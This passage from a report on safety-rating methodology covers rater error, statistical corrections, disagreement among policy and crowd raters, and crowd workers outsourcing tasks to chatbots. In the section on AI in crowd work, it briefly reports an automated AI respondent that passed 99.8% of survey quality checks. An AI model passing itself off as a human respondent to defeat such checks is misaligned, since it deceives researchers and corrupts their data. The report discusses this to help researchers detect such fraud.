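But if the three raters all make the same mistakes, the majority vote is the same as any one rater's vote, and the observed rate stays at 5.75%. It is more realistic to assume that raters share only some of their mistakes. Suppose that every rater wrongly flags the same 2% of safe outputs, perhaps because they mention a weapon in an innocent context, and that each rater's other mistakes are independent and bring the total false-alarm rate to the same 5%. The majority vote of three raters then gives an observed rate of about 3.1%, and adding more raters never lowers it much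 below 3%.

*PlanGuard* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much majority voting can help in practice, although its raters were AI models. Three automated judges labelled plans for robots as safe or unsafe, and three human experts relabelled 1% of the plans without seeing the judges' answers. Measured against the experts' consensus, each judge had an F1 score (which combines the share of unsafe plans it found with the share of its flags that were right) between 89.9% and 91.7%. Their majority vote scored 95.7% and matched the experts on 96% of plans. If each judge was wrong on 8% or 9% of plans, as those F1 scores roughly imply, and their errors were independent, the majority would have been wrong on about 2%. It was wrong on 4%, so the judges probably shared some of their mistakes.

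Mistakes that all raters share are hard to find when people check only the items on which the raters disagree. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets under a single set of categories. Three AI models from different companies labelled each sample, and human adjudicators settled the 12,327 on which the models differed. The other 20,133 samples (62%) kept the label that all three models had given, and no adjudicator saw them.

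### Working back to the true rate

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the single rater above, it gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 / 0.75 = 1%.

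The correction works this well only because the example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. If the researchers estimate specificity at 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate becomes 2.3%. If they estimate it at 0.94, the corrected rate is −0.3%, which is impossible. Errors of this size would be common with a test on 400 safe items, which would give an estimate of specificity with a standard error of about 0.011. Errors in sensitivity change the corrected rate less when unsafe outputs are rare. Estimating sensitivity at 0.70 instead of 0.80 raises the corrected rate only to 1.2%.

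The denominator is zero when a rater flags items at random, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1. No correction can recover a true rate from random flags. When a rater is only slightly better than random, the sum is just above 1, and dividing by such a small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator.

A larger test sample makes the estimates more precise, but they also have to apply to the items in the evaluation. Suppose the rater's specificity was 0.95 on the test items but is 0.90 on the new model's outputs because more of them are borderline. With a true rate of 1%, the rater reports 10.7%, and correcting that figure with the old specificity of 0.95 gives 7.6%.

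Crayton (2026) encountered both problems with AI raters in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*. Crayton asked six chatbots about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with either a neutral request to reconsider or a confident claim that the thing was real. An automated scorer flagged unsupported claims in 39.7% of replies to the neutral prompt and 51.0% of replies to the confident one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. The difference was 7.0 points when measured with a separate AI model, used as the reference. In a check of 48 replies per prompt, the scorer's specificity was 0.96 for the neutral prompt but 0.82 for the confident one. Correcting each rate separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

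That interval is too wide to determine even which prompt led to more unsupported claims. Crayton also shows how much a scorer's apparent quality depends on the sample used to check it. For the neutral prompt, the reference model confirmed 67% of the scorer's flags in a sample weighted towards difficult replies and 96% in a balanced one. Researchers often choose difficult items because they reveal mistakes, but they shouldn't use error rates from such a sample to correct results from an ordinary one.

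### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

The correction needs sensitivity and specificity, and measuring them normally requires gold labels. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate all of these from the ratings alone. Their model assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, the raters' errors are independent. For safe/unsafe ratings it works as follows:

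1. Give each item a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels to estimate that rater's sensitivity and specificity, and count the unsafe labels to estimate the true rate.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe, given who flagged it and who didn't.
4. Repeat step 2 with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, so that an item with a probability of 0.7 counts as 70% unsafe and 30% safe. Then repeat step 3, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

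Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For an item that the first two of three raters flagged and the third passed:

weight for unsafe = true rate × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × (1 − sensitivity₃)

weight for safe = (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × specificity₃

The probability that the item is unsafe is the first weight divided by the sum of the two. The table applies this formula to the 10,000 outputs from the earlier example, with three independent raters and a true rate of 1%.

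| Raters who flag the output | Expected number of outputs | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 | 98% |
| 2 | 109 | 35% |
| 1 | 1,350 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 8,489 | 0.01% |

An output that two of the three raters flagged is more likely to be safe than unsafe, although majority vote would label it unsafe. Unsafe outputs are so rare that two raters wrongly flag a safe output more often than two raters correctly flag an unsafe one and the third misses it.

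The model also gives better raters more influence. Suppose 10% of items are unsafe, and one rater has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, while two others each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. An item flagged only by the first rater has a 71% probability of being unsafe, while an item flagged only by the other two has a 9% probability. Majority vote would label the first item safe and the second unsafe, and both labels would probably be wrong.

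Raters' accuracy can be estimated from their ratings alone. If their errors are independent, any agreement beyond what their flagging rates would produce by chance must come from the true labels. Three raters are enough in principle. Their flags can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, plus the true rate. One ambiguity remains, because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" throughout would fit the ratings equally well. Starting from the majority vote resolves it by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong.

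However, estimating seven unknowns from seven numbers leaves no data to test whether the raters' errors are independent. More raters would make such a test possible, but any mistakes the raters share would still raise the model's estimates of their accuracy. If the three raters in the first example made identical errors, they would agree on every item, and the model would estimate that all three were perfect and that the true rate was 5.75%. In the example where every rater wrongly flags the same 2% of safe outputs, it would estimate a true rate of 2.9%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97. The real values are 1%, 0.80 and 0.95, so the model overstates both the raters' accuracy and the chatbot's rate of unsafe outputs.

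Assuming a single true label causes a different problem, because raters can be scored as inaccurate merely for holding an opinion that is less common among the recruits. Suppose ten people rate 1,000 images, of which 100 are sexually explicit, 100 show ethnic stereotypes and 800 are innocuous. Seven raters flag only the explicit images, while three flag the stereotypes as well, and all ten apply their views without mistakes. Starting from the majority vote, the Dawid–Skene model gives an unsafe rate of 10%, perfect scores for the seven, and a specificity of 0.89 for the other three. If the researchers had instead recruited seven people who object to stereotypes and three who don't, the unsafe rate would be 20%, and the three who flag only explicit images would have a sensitivity of 0.5. The images and the two opinions are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of how many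 people with each opinion were recruited.

Dawid and Skene's method therefore suits tasks where raters apply a clear rule and make mistakes independently. It is much less suitable for judging whether a stereotype is harmful. Policy raters may not meet its conditions either, because their shared training makes them likely to make the same mistakes.

### Policy raters and diverse raters on the same images

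Two papers compare the policy raters' labels for the 1,000 Adversarial Nibbler images with the crowd workers' opinions, which form a dataset called DIVE. The researchers balanced the group of crowd workers by age, gender and ethnicity, so they call them "diverse raters". One paper uses the policy raters' labels as the standard, and the other uses the crowd workers' opinions.

In their 2024 report, Rastogi and colleagues treated the policy raters' most common label as correct and scored the diverse raters against it. In their 2025 paper, they treated the diverse raters as correct and counted how often the policy raters missed something. An image of the secretary that only the diverse raters flagged would be a false alarm by the diverse raters in the 2024 report and a miss by the policy raters in the 2025 paper.

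To get one score per image from the diverse raters, both papers took the higher of each rater's two answers (harm to oneself and harm to others), then used the most common of these values across raters. An image counted as unsafe if its score reached a threshold, and the researchers tried several.

In the 2024 report, 25% of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the diverse raters. Disagreement was greatest over bias, a category that covers stereotypes and hate. But the policy raters called some violent images unsafe that the diverse raters called safe. An earlier dataset of chatbot conversations also showed the opposite overall pattern, with gold labels that leaned more towards "unsafe" than the crowd's ratings did. So policy raters aren't simply more lenient than the public. Rastogi and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but they point out that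 pictures are more open to interpretation than sentences. For example, the words "Asian man" are explicit, but viewers may disagree about whether a picture shows one.

The 2025 paper found much the same when it compared types of harm. The policy raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe by majority vote. They missed a large share of the images in the bias category that the diverse raters considered unsafe, and a smaller share of the explicit and violent ones. Two AI safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed many biased images. The table shows how often the policy raters and both classifiers gave the same verdict.

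| Type of harm | Pairs | All three "safe" | All three "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

Someone had submitted each of these images as unsafe. On 68% of the bias images, the policy raters and both classifiers disagreed with that person. Combining the three by majority vote would help little in an evaluation of bias, because they tend to pass the same images.

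The comparison can't show whether policy raters are bad at recognising bias. They may have applied their policy correctly, in which case the gap is in the policy, as the 2024 report suggests. Using the higher of two scores also pushes the diverse raters' verdicts towards "unsafe". Nobody recorded the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their training from that of their demographics.

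The percentages don't apply to generated images in general either. The researchers chose pairs on which the policy raters had disagreed with each other or with the submitter. In the full Adversarial Nibbler collection, all five policy raters had called 2,308 of about 5,200 pairs unsafe. Only 55 such pairs are in the set of 1,000, so a random sample would have shown far more agreement.

### Checking an order of risk

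People who can't agree where to draw the line between safe and unsafe may still agree which of two items is worse. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SafeAtlas-VL* on a dataset of 1.5 million images, requests and replies with five levels of risk. The levels for requests and replies come from the verdicts of three automated judges. Items that all three called safe went into the lowest level, and items that all three called unsafe went into the highest. The researchers sorted the other combinations of verdicts into the three middle levels after checking how often items with each combination were unsafe in two older datasets.

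Three annotators then compared 500 pairs each, choosing the riskier item or calling a tie. Equal numbers of pairs came from the same level, adjacent levels, and levels further apart.

| Distance between the two items | Same order as the dataset | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent levels | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

For pairs from the same level, the annotators saw equal risk in 67.6% of cases and a difference in the rest.

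When the annotators chose a side, they agreed with the dataset on about 80% of adjacent pairs and 93% of more distant ones. The order is real but coarse, so a model that scores one level better than another on a single item may not be better. The figures also imply that only one person judged each pair, so a disagreement could just as easily be the annotator's mistake as the dataset's.

Another concern is that the levels measure how clear a violation is, which isn't the same as how serious it is. An item reaches the top level when three judges agree that it is unsafe. A plain insult might qualify, while subtle but dangerous instructions might divide the judges and land in the middle. Clear violations are often serious too, which would explain why people mostly confirmed the order.

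### How often gold labels are wrong

When raters are scored against gold labels, mistakes in the labels count as rater errors. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 outputs are truly unsafe, and that the gold labels are right except that they also mark 1% of the safe outputs, or 99, as unsafe. A perfect rater would flag only 100 of the 199 outputs labeled unsafe, and so would appear to have a sensitivity of only about 50%.

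Labelling errors are common even in well-known test sets. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites earlier work that found wrong labels on an average of 3.4% of items in ten popular datasets. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the models. The datasets mostly covered ordinary things, such as objects in photos and product reviews. Safety labels depend more on judgement, so their error rates may well be higher.

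Two audits of safety datasets did find many errors, but in opposite directions. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 cases in which its safety filter, which judges users' requests rather than models' replies, had disagreed with the labels in public benchmarks. By the company's own policy, the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of the cases. Of the requests labelled harmful that the filter had passed, 77% were mislabelled, compared with 3% of the requests labelled safe that it had flagged. One request labelled harmful was "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting the labels reduced the rate at which the smaller version of the filter missed harmful requests from 9.5% to 3.1%.

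*CourtGuard* looked for harmful items that benchmarks had labelled safe. Its system, in which AI models debate whether a reply breaks a policy, flagged possible violations, and researchers changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed. They changed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% of those in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot. ToxicChat is also one of the seven benchmarks on which Astroware tested its filter.

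One audit found that benchmarks label too many harmless things harmful, and the other found that they miss real harm. Both could be right, since one judged requests and the other replies, and they applied different policies. But each audit examined only cases where its own system disagreed with the labels, so neither could find errors that the system and the benchmark shared. Astroware also had an interest in finding that its filter's misses were the benchmarks' mistakes, and its 51.5% is a share of disputed cases, not the error rate of any dataset. The unanimous vote in the other audit makes its corrections more credible, but that audit searched only for missed violations, so it could not find harmless items that the benchmark had labelled unsafe.

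Checking every label avoids this problem, as does checking a sample chosen regardless of who disagreed. Wang and colleagues had reviewers check 4,500 items from SafeAtlas-VL, spread evenly over 15 kinds of harm. The reviewers judged 94.3% of them correct. For *ATBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, five members of the research team reviewed all 1,000 records of an agent's actions. They changed only five safe/unsafe labels, four of them from unsafe to safe. But in 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe records, they corrected at least one of the more detailed labels, which describe the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the harm that could follow.

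## Why raters disagree

In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones to label online text for stigma about mental illness. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The three agreed on 39% of items, down from 62% in the previous round, when all three annotators were experienced.

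The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, read the guidelines in a different but reasonable way, or had a broader idea of what stigmatises people. The percentages fit all three explanations. The right response would be more training in the first case, better guidelines in the second, and a decision about whose idea of stigma the labels should represent in the third.

### Failure, ambiguity and pluralism

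Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these sources of disagreement operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism.

In an operational failure, the rater misunderstands the task or does it carelessly. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to buy a gun without a background check, and the chatbot refuses. The rater is instructed to label only the reply, but marks it unsafe because the conversation is about something dangerous. This mistake is hard to spot because the rater has read every word and correctly recognised a dangerous request. The remedy is clearer instructions, training and quality control.

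A policy is ambiguous when its wording allows several readings. If a policy bans "offensive language" and a chatbot quotes wartime insults for a history lesson, one rater may flag the quotation and another may pass it. Both are already following the policy, so resolving the disagreement requires adding a rule about quotations, not training the raters to follow the policy more closely.

With value pluralism, raters understand the item and the question but disagree about what is harmful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in eight countries. People in all eight judged support for mass murder very harmful but differed widely about sexually explicit language. Two raters could therefore disagree about an explicit love scene that a chatbot wrote for a novelist without either being mistaken. Oesterling and colleagues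 recommend deliberation about how to accommodate such differences.

Ambiguity and pluralism can't always be separated. As an example, Oesterling and colleagues cite the principle in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". If a chatbot helps a user write the rules of a men-only club, one rater might approve because people should be free to choose their company, while another might object because the rules exclude women. The principle is ambiguous because it doesn't rank freedom and equality, but adding a ranking would mean choosing between the raters' values.

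A reader's background can also change what an item seems to mean, not just how sensitive they are to it. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses social-media posts without slurs or calls for harm. The researchers chose posts in which someone with direct experience of the targeted group would plausibly see a different implication than other readers would. They deliberately collected the hardest cases, so the posts can't show how common such differences are.

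For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams. They identified five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. Impossibility, which has no obvious place in the three-way scheme, is a useful category for image ratings because a picture may be too garbled for even a careful rater with a perfect policy to judge.

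### Inferring a rater's rule from the labels

The obvious way to find out why raters disagree is to ask them. But written explanations take time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead work backwards from the labels. Their Annotator Policy Model is a simple imitation of one annotator, which they build and use as follows:

1. They make a list of concepts. GPT-4o went through BeaverTails and listed words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
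2. They mark which concepts each text contains. Software measures how close the text is in meaning to each concept and keeps about ten per text. A mark for "weapon" means only that the text mentions one, and leaves open whether the mention is harmful.
3. They fit a simple rule that predicts the annotator's safe/unsafe labels from the concepts.
4. They compare the rules of two annotators and list what appears in one but not the other.

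The researchers tried two kinds of rule. One is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each concept in the text:

probability of "unsafe" = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃))

Here each c is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the concept's weight for this annotator, and b is a starting value, normally negative. The weights can't be negative, so a text counts as safe until it contains concepts with enough combined weight to make it "unsafe". The other kind of rule lists combinations of concepts, such as "weapon and instructions" or "drug and dosage", and a text that matches any of them counts as unsafe.

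Both kinds are easy to read, but neither can count a concept as making a text safer. This is awkward for policies like that of MLCommons, under which a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable. The model would need a special concept, such as "advice without a disclaimer", to represent that rule.

The researchers validated the method using five AI models as annotators. On a part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, the regression predicted 73% to 82% of each annotator's labels correctly. The paper's summary reports accuracy above 80%, but the regression exceeded 80% for only three of the five annotators on this dataset and for none on the other, WildGuardMix. Accuracy also doesn't show how many unsafe labels the rules miss. On WildGuardMix, the lists of combinations caught only 48% to 62% of the texts that the annotators labelled unsafe.

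Another test used two artificial annotators with a known difference. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice" and drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". The fitted rules recovered the difference, with drug concepts distinctive of Alice and weapon concepts distinctive of Bob. In a final test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a rule relied on. If the annotator had used those concepts, the label should change. The rule's prediction matched the annotator's new label for most of the edited texts. However, some edits only added a disclaimer, so a changed label doesn't always confirm the rule.

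### What the rules showed about human raters

The researchers then studied DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Their new list of concepts for this dataset separates what the user does from what the chatbot does, with entries such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: changing the subject". They fitted one rule to each person's labels and another to the gold labels from safety experts, then looked for combinations of concepts that appeared only in the individual's rule.

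Some raters consistently flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful and the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as operational failure, because the task was to judge the chatbot. Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others flagged follow-up questions about harmful topics. The examples of all three patterns had a gold label of "safe", but the researchers attribute the last two patterns to policy ambiguity, because the policy didn't specify whether deflecting was sufficient or follow-up questions were acceptable. They also compared the rules of demographic groups, as evidence of value pluralism.

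These findings can help anyone revising the instructions, but they are weaker evidence of why raters disagree, because the researchers had to decide which source of disagreement each pattern belonged to. A rater who flags a polite reply to a racist user may have forgotten to judge only the reply, or may believe that a chatbot shouldn't be polite to such a user. The labels, and therefore the fitted rule, would be the same in either case. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why, and suggest collecting explanations as a next step. Asking this rater about two or three of the flagged replies would probably show which explanation is right, and researchers could use the fitted rule to choose the replies.

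### Inattention, fatigue and the wording of the question

Researchers usually use attention checks to look for operational failure. The DIVE study used harmless images as checks, which couldn't catch a rater who marked everything "not harmful", so Rastogi and colleagues treated more than 35 "not harmful" answers as a warning sign. They also looked for formulaic answers across the two harm questions and ratings that took less than 10 to 15 seconds. They excused a wrong answer on a check if the rater had chosen "unsure" or left a comment that explained it.

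Passing attention checks shows that someone is reading, but not that they understand the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, one annotator passed the checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other annotators on one of the two questions. The researchers excluded this person before the main round. That was sensible if the annotator had misunderstood the question, but a mistake if they had understood it and held an unusual view. Either way, excluding people for disagreeing raises agreement among those who remain.

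Tired raters may give the same label several times in a row more often. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled texts by sentiment. At first, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The pattern was clear for only two of the three annotators, and a batch that happened to contain more similar texts would also produce longer runs. Rating software normally records the order of the labels, so run lengths are easy to check.

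Raters may also disagree because the question leaves too much to their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them the same 200 tweets.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
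| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about "criteria" made no real difference by itself. Annotators given a short definition disagreed about as much as those asked for a personal opinion, and largely about the same tweets, so they probably relied on their own views. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. This experiment is better evidence than most comparisons of datasets because every group rated the same tweets and annotators were randomly assigned to a question.

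There is less evidence on how the choice of scale affects disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) predicts that annotators would disagree less about posts on the border between "offensive" and "hateful" if they could use a graduated scale of harm. This is plausible, since two people with nearly the same view of a post may have to choose different labels. But a graduated scale also gives raters more ways to differ, and the annotators of Punjabi songs agreed less about severity than about whether a passage contained profanity. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction by randomly assigning raters to use either the labels or a graduated scale on the same safety items.

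### Crowd workers who let AI answer

Crowd workers can now ask a chatbot to do their task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They suspected AI use if someone had copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, had pasted at least once per open question, or had admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, which also supplied DIVE's raters, and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

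Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but the rate was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of responses were now useless for another reason, such as answering "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, no AI use was detected after participants were asked not to use it, but the rate was already so low that any effect would be hard to measure.

Fully automated survey responses appear to be much rarer. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials, so such fraud is possible. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a later study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and in around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study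 and supplied the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. Some apparent bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in paid surveys, in which people with little English buy and sell worker accounts.

AI use is harder to police in safety ratings than in survey answers because most ratings are clicks. A rater can read a chatbot's verdict in another window and click "unsafe" without pasting anything. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which crowd workers judged posts about well-being, prohibited AI, blocked known AI browsing tools and discarded ratings if the worker had selected and copied the post. Taking a screenshot would get around the copying check. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed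 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had experience collecting free-text answers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers in their data. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Safety raters who secretly consulted the same chatbot would probably agree with each other more, unlike careless raters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers tag excerpts from community discussions by theme, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. Those given suggestions adopted so many that the overall distribution of labels changed, and AI models scored higher against the resulting labels. These workers were no faster than workers without suggestions, and they failed checks of understanding about as often. If safety raters relied on a chatbot in a similar way, an automated judge would probably appear to match human opinion better than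 it does.

### What image raters wrote in their comments

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang and colleagues analysed raters' comments on the Adversarial Nibbler images to find out why the raters disagreed. The 5,372 comments accompany 16.8% of the ratings. Of the 637 raters, 213 wrote no comments and 90 wrote more than 20 each, so talkative raters are overrepresented. The researchers read the comments image by image, starting with the images that had the most, and grouped what they read into themes. They also had GPT-4o label each comment with the moral concerns it expressed, such as care for others, equality, or purity, which is related to disgust.

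Many comments didn't fit the listed reasons (violence, sexual content, and stereotypes or hate). Raters used words for fear most often about violent images and second most often about images they had marked as not harmful, so an image could frighten someone who didn't consider it unsafe. In 168 comments, raters were confused by the prompt or by what the picture showed. Some supplied a story that the picture only hinted at, such as how an animal had ended up on a road. Raters who noticed nudity also seemed to pay less attention to stereotypes or violence in the same image.

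Raters who all found an image harmful also disagreed about why. For the picture of the secretary, raters gave sexual content as a reason 19 times and stereotypes 18 times. With a safe/unsafe label, these raters would appear to agree, but a developer who made the secretary's clothes more modest would satisfy only some of them.

GPT-4o found moral language in 24.4% of the comments but only 7.0% of the prompts. Comments that mentioned care, equality or purity tended to accompany higher harm scores, and those about care and purity also tended to accompany slightly lower agreement. The purity result is doubtful because, in a test on 5,000 Reddit posts and comments labelled by trained people, GPT-4o found only 20% of those that expressed purity, and 69% of its purity labels were wrong. For care, 75% of its labels were right, but it still missed more than half of the cases.

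The instructions asked raters to draw on their own values and experiences, so it isn't surprising that they went beyond the categories. Their comments are useful mainly as evidence that raters can disagree for several reasons within one set of ratings. A rater who judged the prompt when asked to prioritise the image did not follow the instructions. The picture of the man in red paint was ambiguous, since one rater wrote that he was covered in blood and another pointed out that it was paint in the prompt. The raters who called the secretary a stereotype and the four who marked her picture "not harmful" probably differed in their values.

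### When disagreement is information

Wang and colleagues are among many researchers who argue that disagreement is information about how people see harm, and that evaluators shouldn't discard it as noise. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The raters were paying attention.
2. They understood the item and the task.
3. Their differences are stable, so the same people would disagree in the same way on another day.
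4. Their differences are relevant to the question that the evaluation asks.

If all four are true, a three-to-two split shows that people like these raters are divided about the item, and a majority label hides the division. If one is false, the split may show something else. Kraus and Kroll defend the argument only for subjective tasks, and they accept that even those contain some noise. If people disagree about the number of words in a document, somebody has miscounted, but to identify sexist language they have to draw on their own beliefs.

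The easiest assumption to check is that raters are paying attention, although their use of AI has made the usual checks less reliable. Attention checks can miss raters who misunderstand the task, such as the DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot. An "unsure" option and a few follow-up questions would catch some of these misunderstandings.

Stability is harder to establish because people must rate the same items twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains why this matters by separating a rater's view from the rating that the person happens to give:

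rater's view of an item = average view of the item + this rater's personal difference

A rating may also differ from the rater's own view because people express their views inconsistently. The evidence on how much disagreement is stable is mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low (alpha = 0.33), but when they rated a pair again much later, their second rating was always within one point of their first. Their differences were apparently stable, although one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale.

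*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found the opposite. Its annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores for 250 texts hardly correlated with one another. When two of the annotators scored these texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. Much of the original disagreement was therefore temporary. Neither study is about safety, but the crowd workers who relabelled offensive texts for Abercrombie and colleagues also changed about a quarter of their answers within two weeks. A single round of safety ratings may not record settled opinions.

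Even a stable difference between raters may be irrelevant to what an evaluation is meant to measure. For example, a rater who is attentive and understands the picture may always find badly drawn faces disturbing. That rater's responses are useful for studying how people react to generated images, but not for determining whether an image generator produces violent content. Rater severity is also stable, but it doesn't indicate which images are more harmful.

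### Evaluations that apply a fixed policy

Many evaluations ask raters to apply rules rather than give their personal views. A company measuring how often its chatbot breaks company rules, for example, needs raters who apply those rules whether or not they like them. According to this objection, raters' personal differences are irrelevant by design in such evaluations, and any disagreement is an error to correct.

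Röttger and colleagues call this approach prescriptive. They contrast it with descriptive rating, which surveys people's own beliefs, and consider both legitimate. In prescriptive rating, disagreement means that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and either problem should be fixed. Another advantage is that outsiders can read the guidelines and criticise the view of harm they contain. The tweet experiment also suggests that raters with detailed guidelines can set aside much of their personal opinion.

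No policy covers every case. A whistleblower's copy of the guidelines for Facebook moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, yet Röttger and colleagues still expect raters to meet cases that guidelines don't resolve and to use their own judgement. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts can disagree even about criminal law, where the rules are highly prescriptive. The DICES raters who objected when a chatbot changed the subject had found a case their guidelines did not cover. An evaluator who treated their labels as errors would have trained them to accept deflection, although no one had decided that it was acceptable.

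A compliance test shouldn't count a rater's dislike of a rule as a violation by the chatbot. But when careful raters keep disagreeing under a fixed policy, their disagreement shows where the policy's wording is incomplete. It is worth keeping a record of that disagreement even if the test requires a single final label.

Evaluators who don't decide whether they want raters to apply criteria or give personal opinions get the benefits of neither. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the group given a short definition was supposed to apply criteria but apparently gave personal opinions. If this had been a safety evaluation, its results would have appeared to measure compliance but would have depended largely on which 20 people had signed up.

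## How ratings differ between groups of raters

If a result can depend on who signs up to rate, evaluators need to know whether ratings tend to differ by age, gender or background. Google researchers built DICES, the set of chatbot conversations, and DIVE, the set of image ratings, to find out.

### DICES: chatbot conversations

The conversations in DICES come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into an unsafe reply. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two samples from this collection. For the smaller one, 123 people in the United States each rated the last reply in all 350 conversations, so no group could seem stricter just because it had seen worse conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories.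 After they removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, 104 raters and 36,400 ratings remained.

Raters answered 16 questions about each reply, on harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". 33% of ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". Because one "yes" was enough, a rater who mistakenly ticked "yes" on a random 2% of the questions would mark about 28% of harmless replies unsafe, so a group's high unsafe rate could come from more frequent mistakes as well as from stronger views. Even so, the crowd was more lenient than Google's safety experts. For 30% of the conversations, the experts' gold label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority vote was "safe"; the reverse was true of only 4%.

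The larger sample has 990 conversations and 173 raters, who lived in the United States or India and each rated only some of the conversations. The researchers collected the ratings in two rounds, four months apart. Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues report in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* that each round had 96 raters and that only 19 people took part in both. In the second round, every conversation received 40 ratings. For about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split 25 to 15 or closer, so the result of a majority vote among three or five raters would have been close to random.

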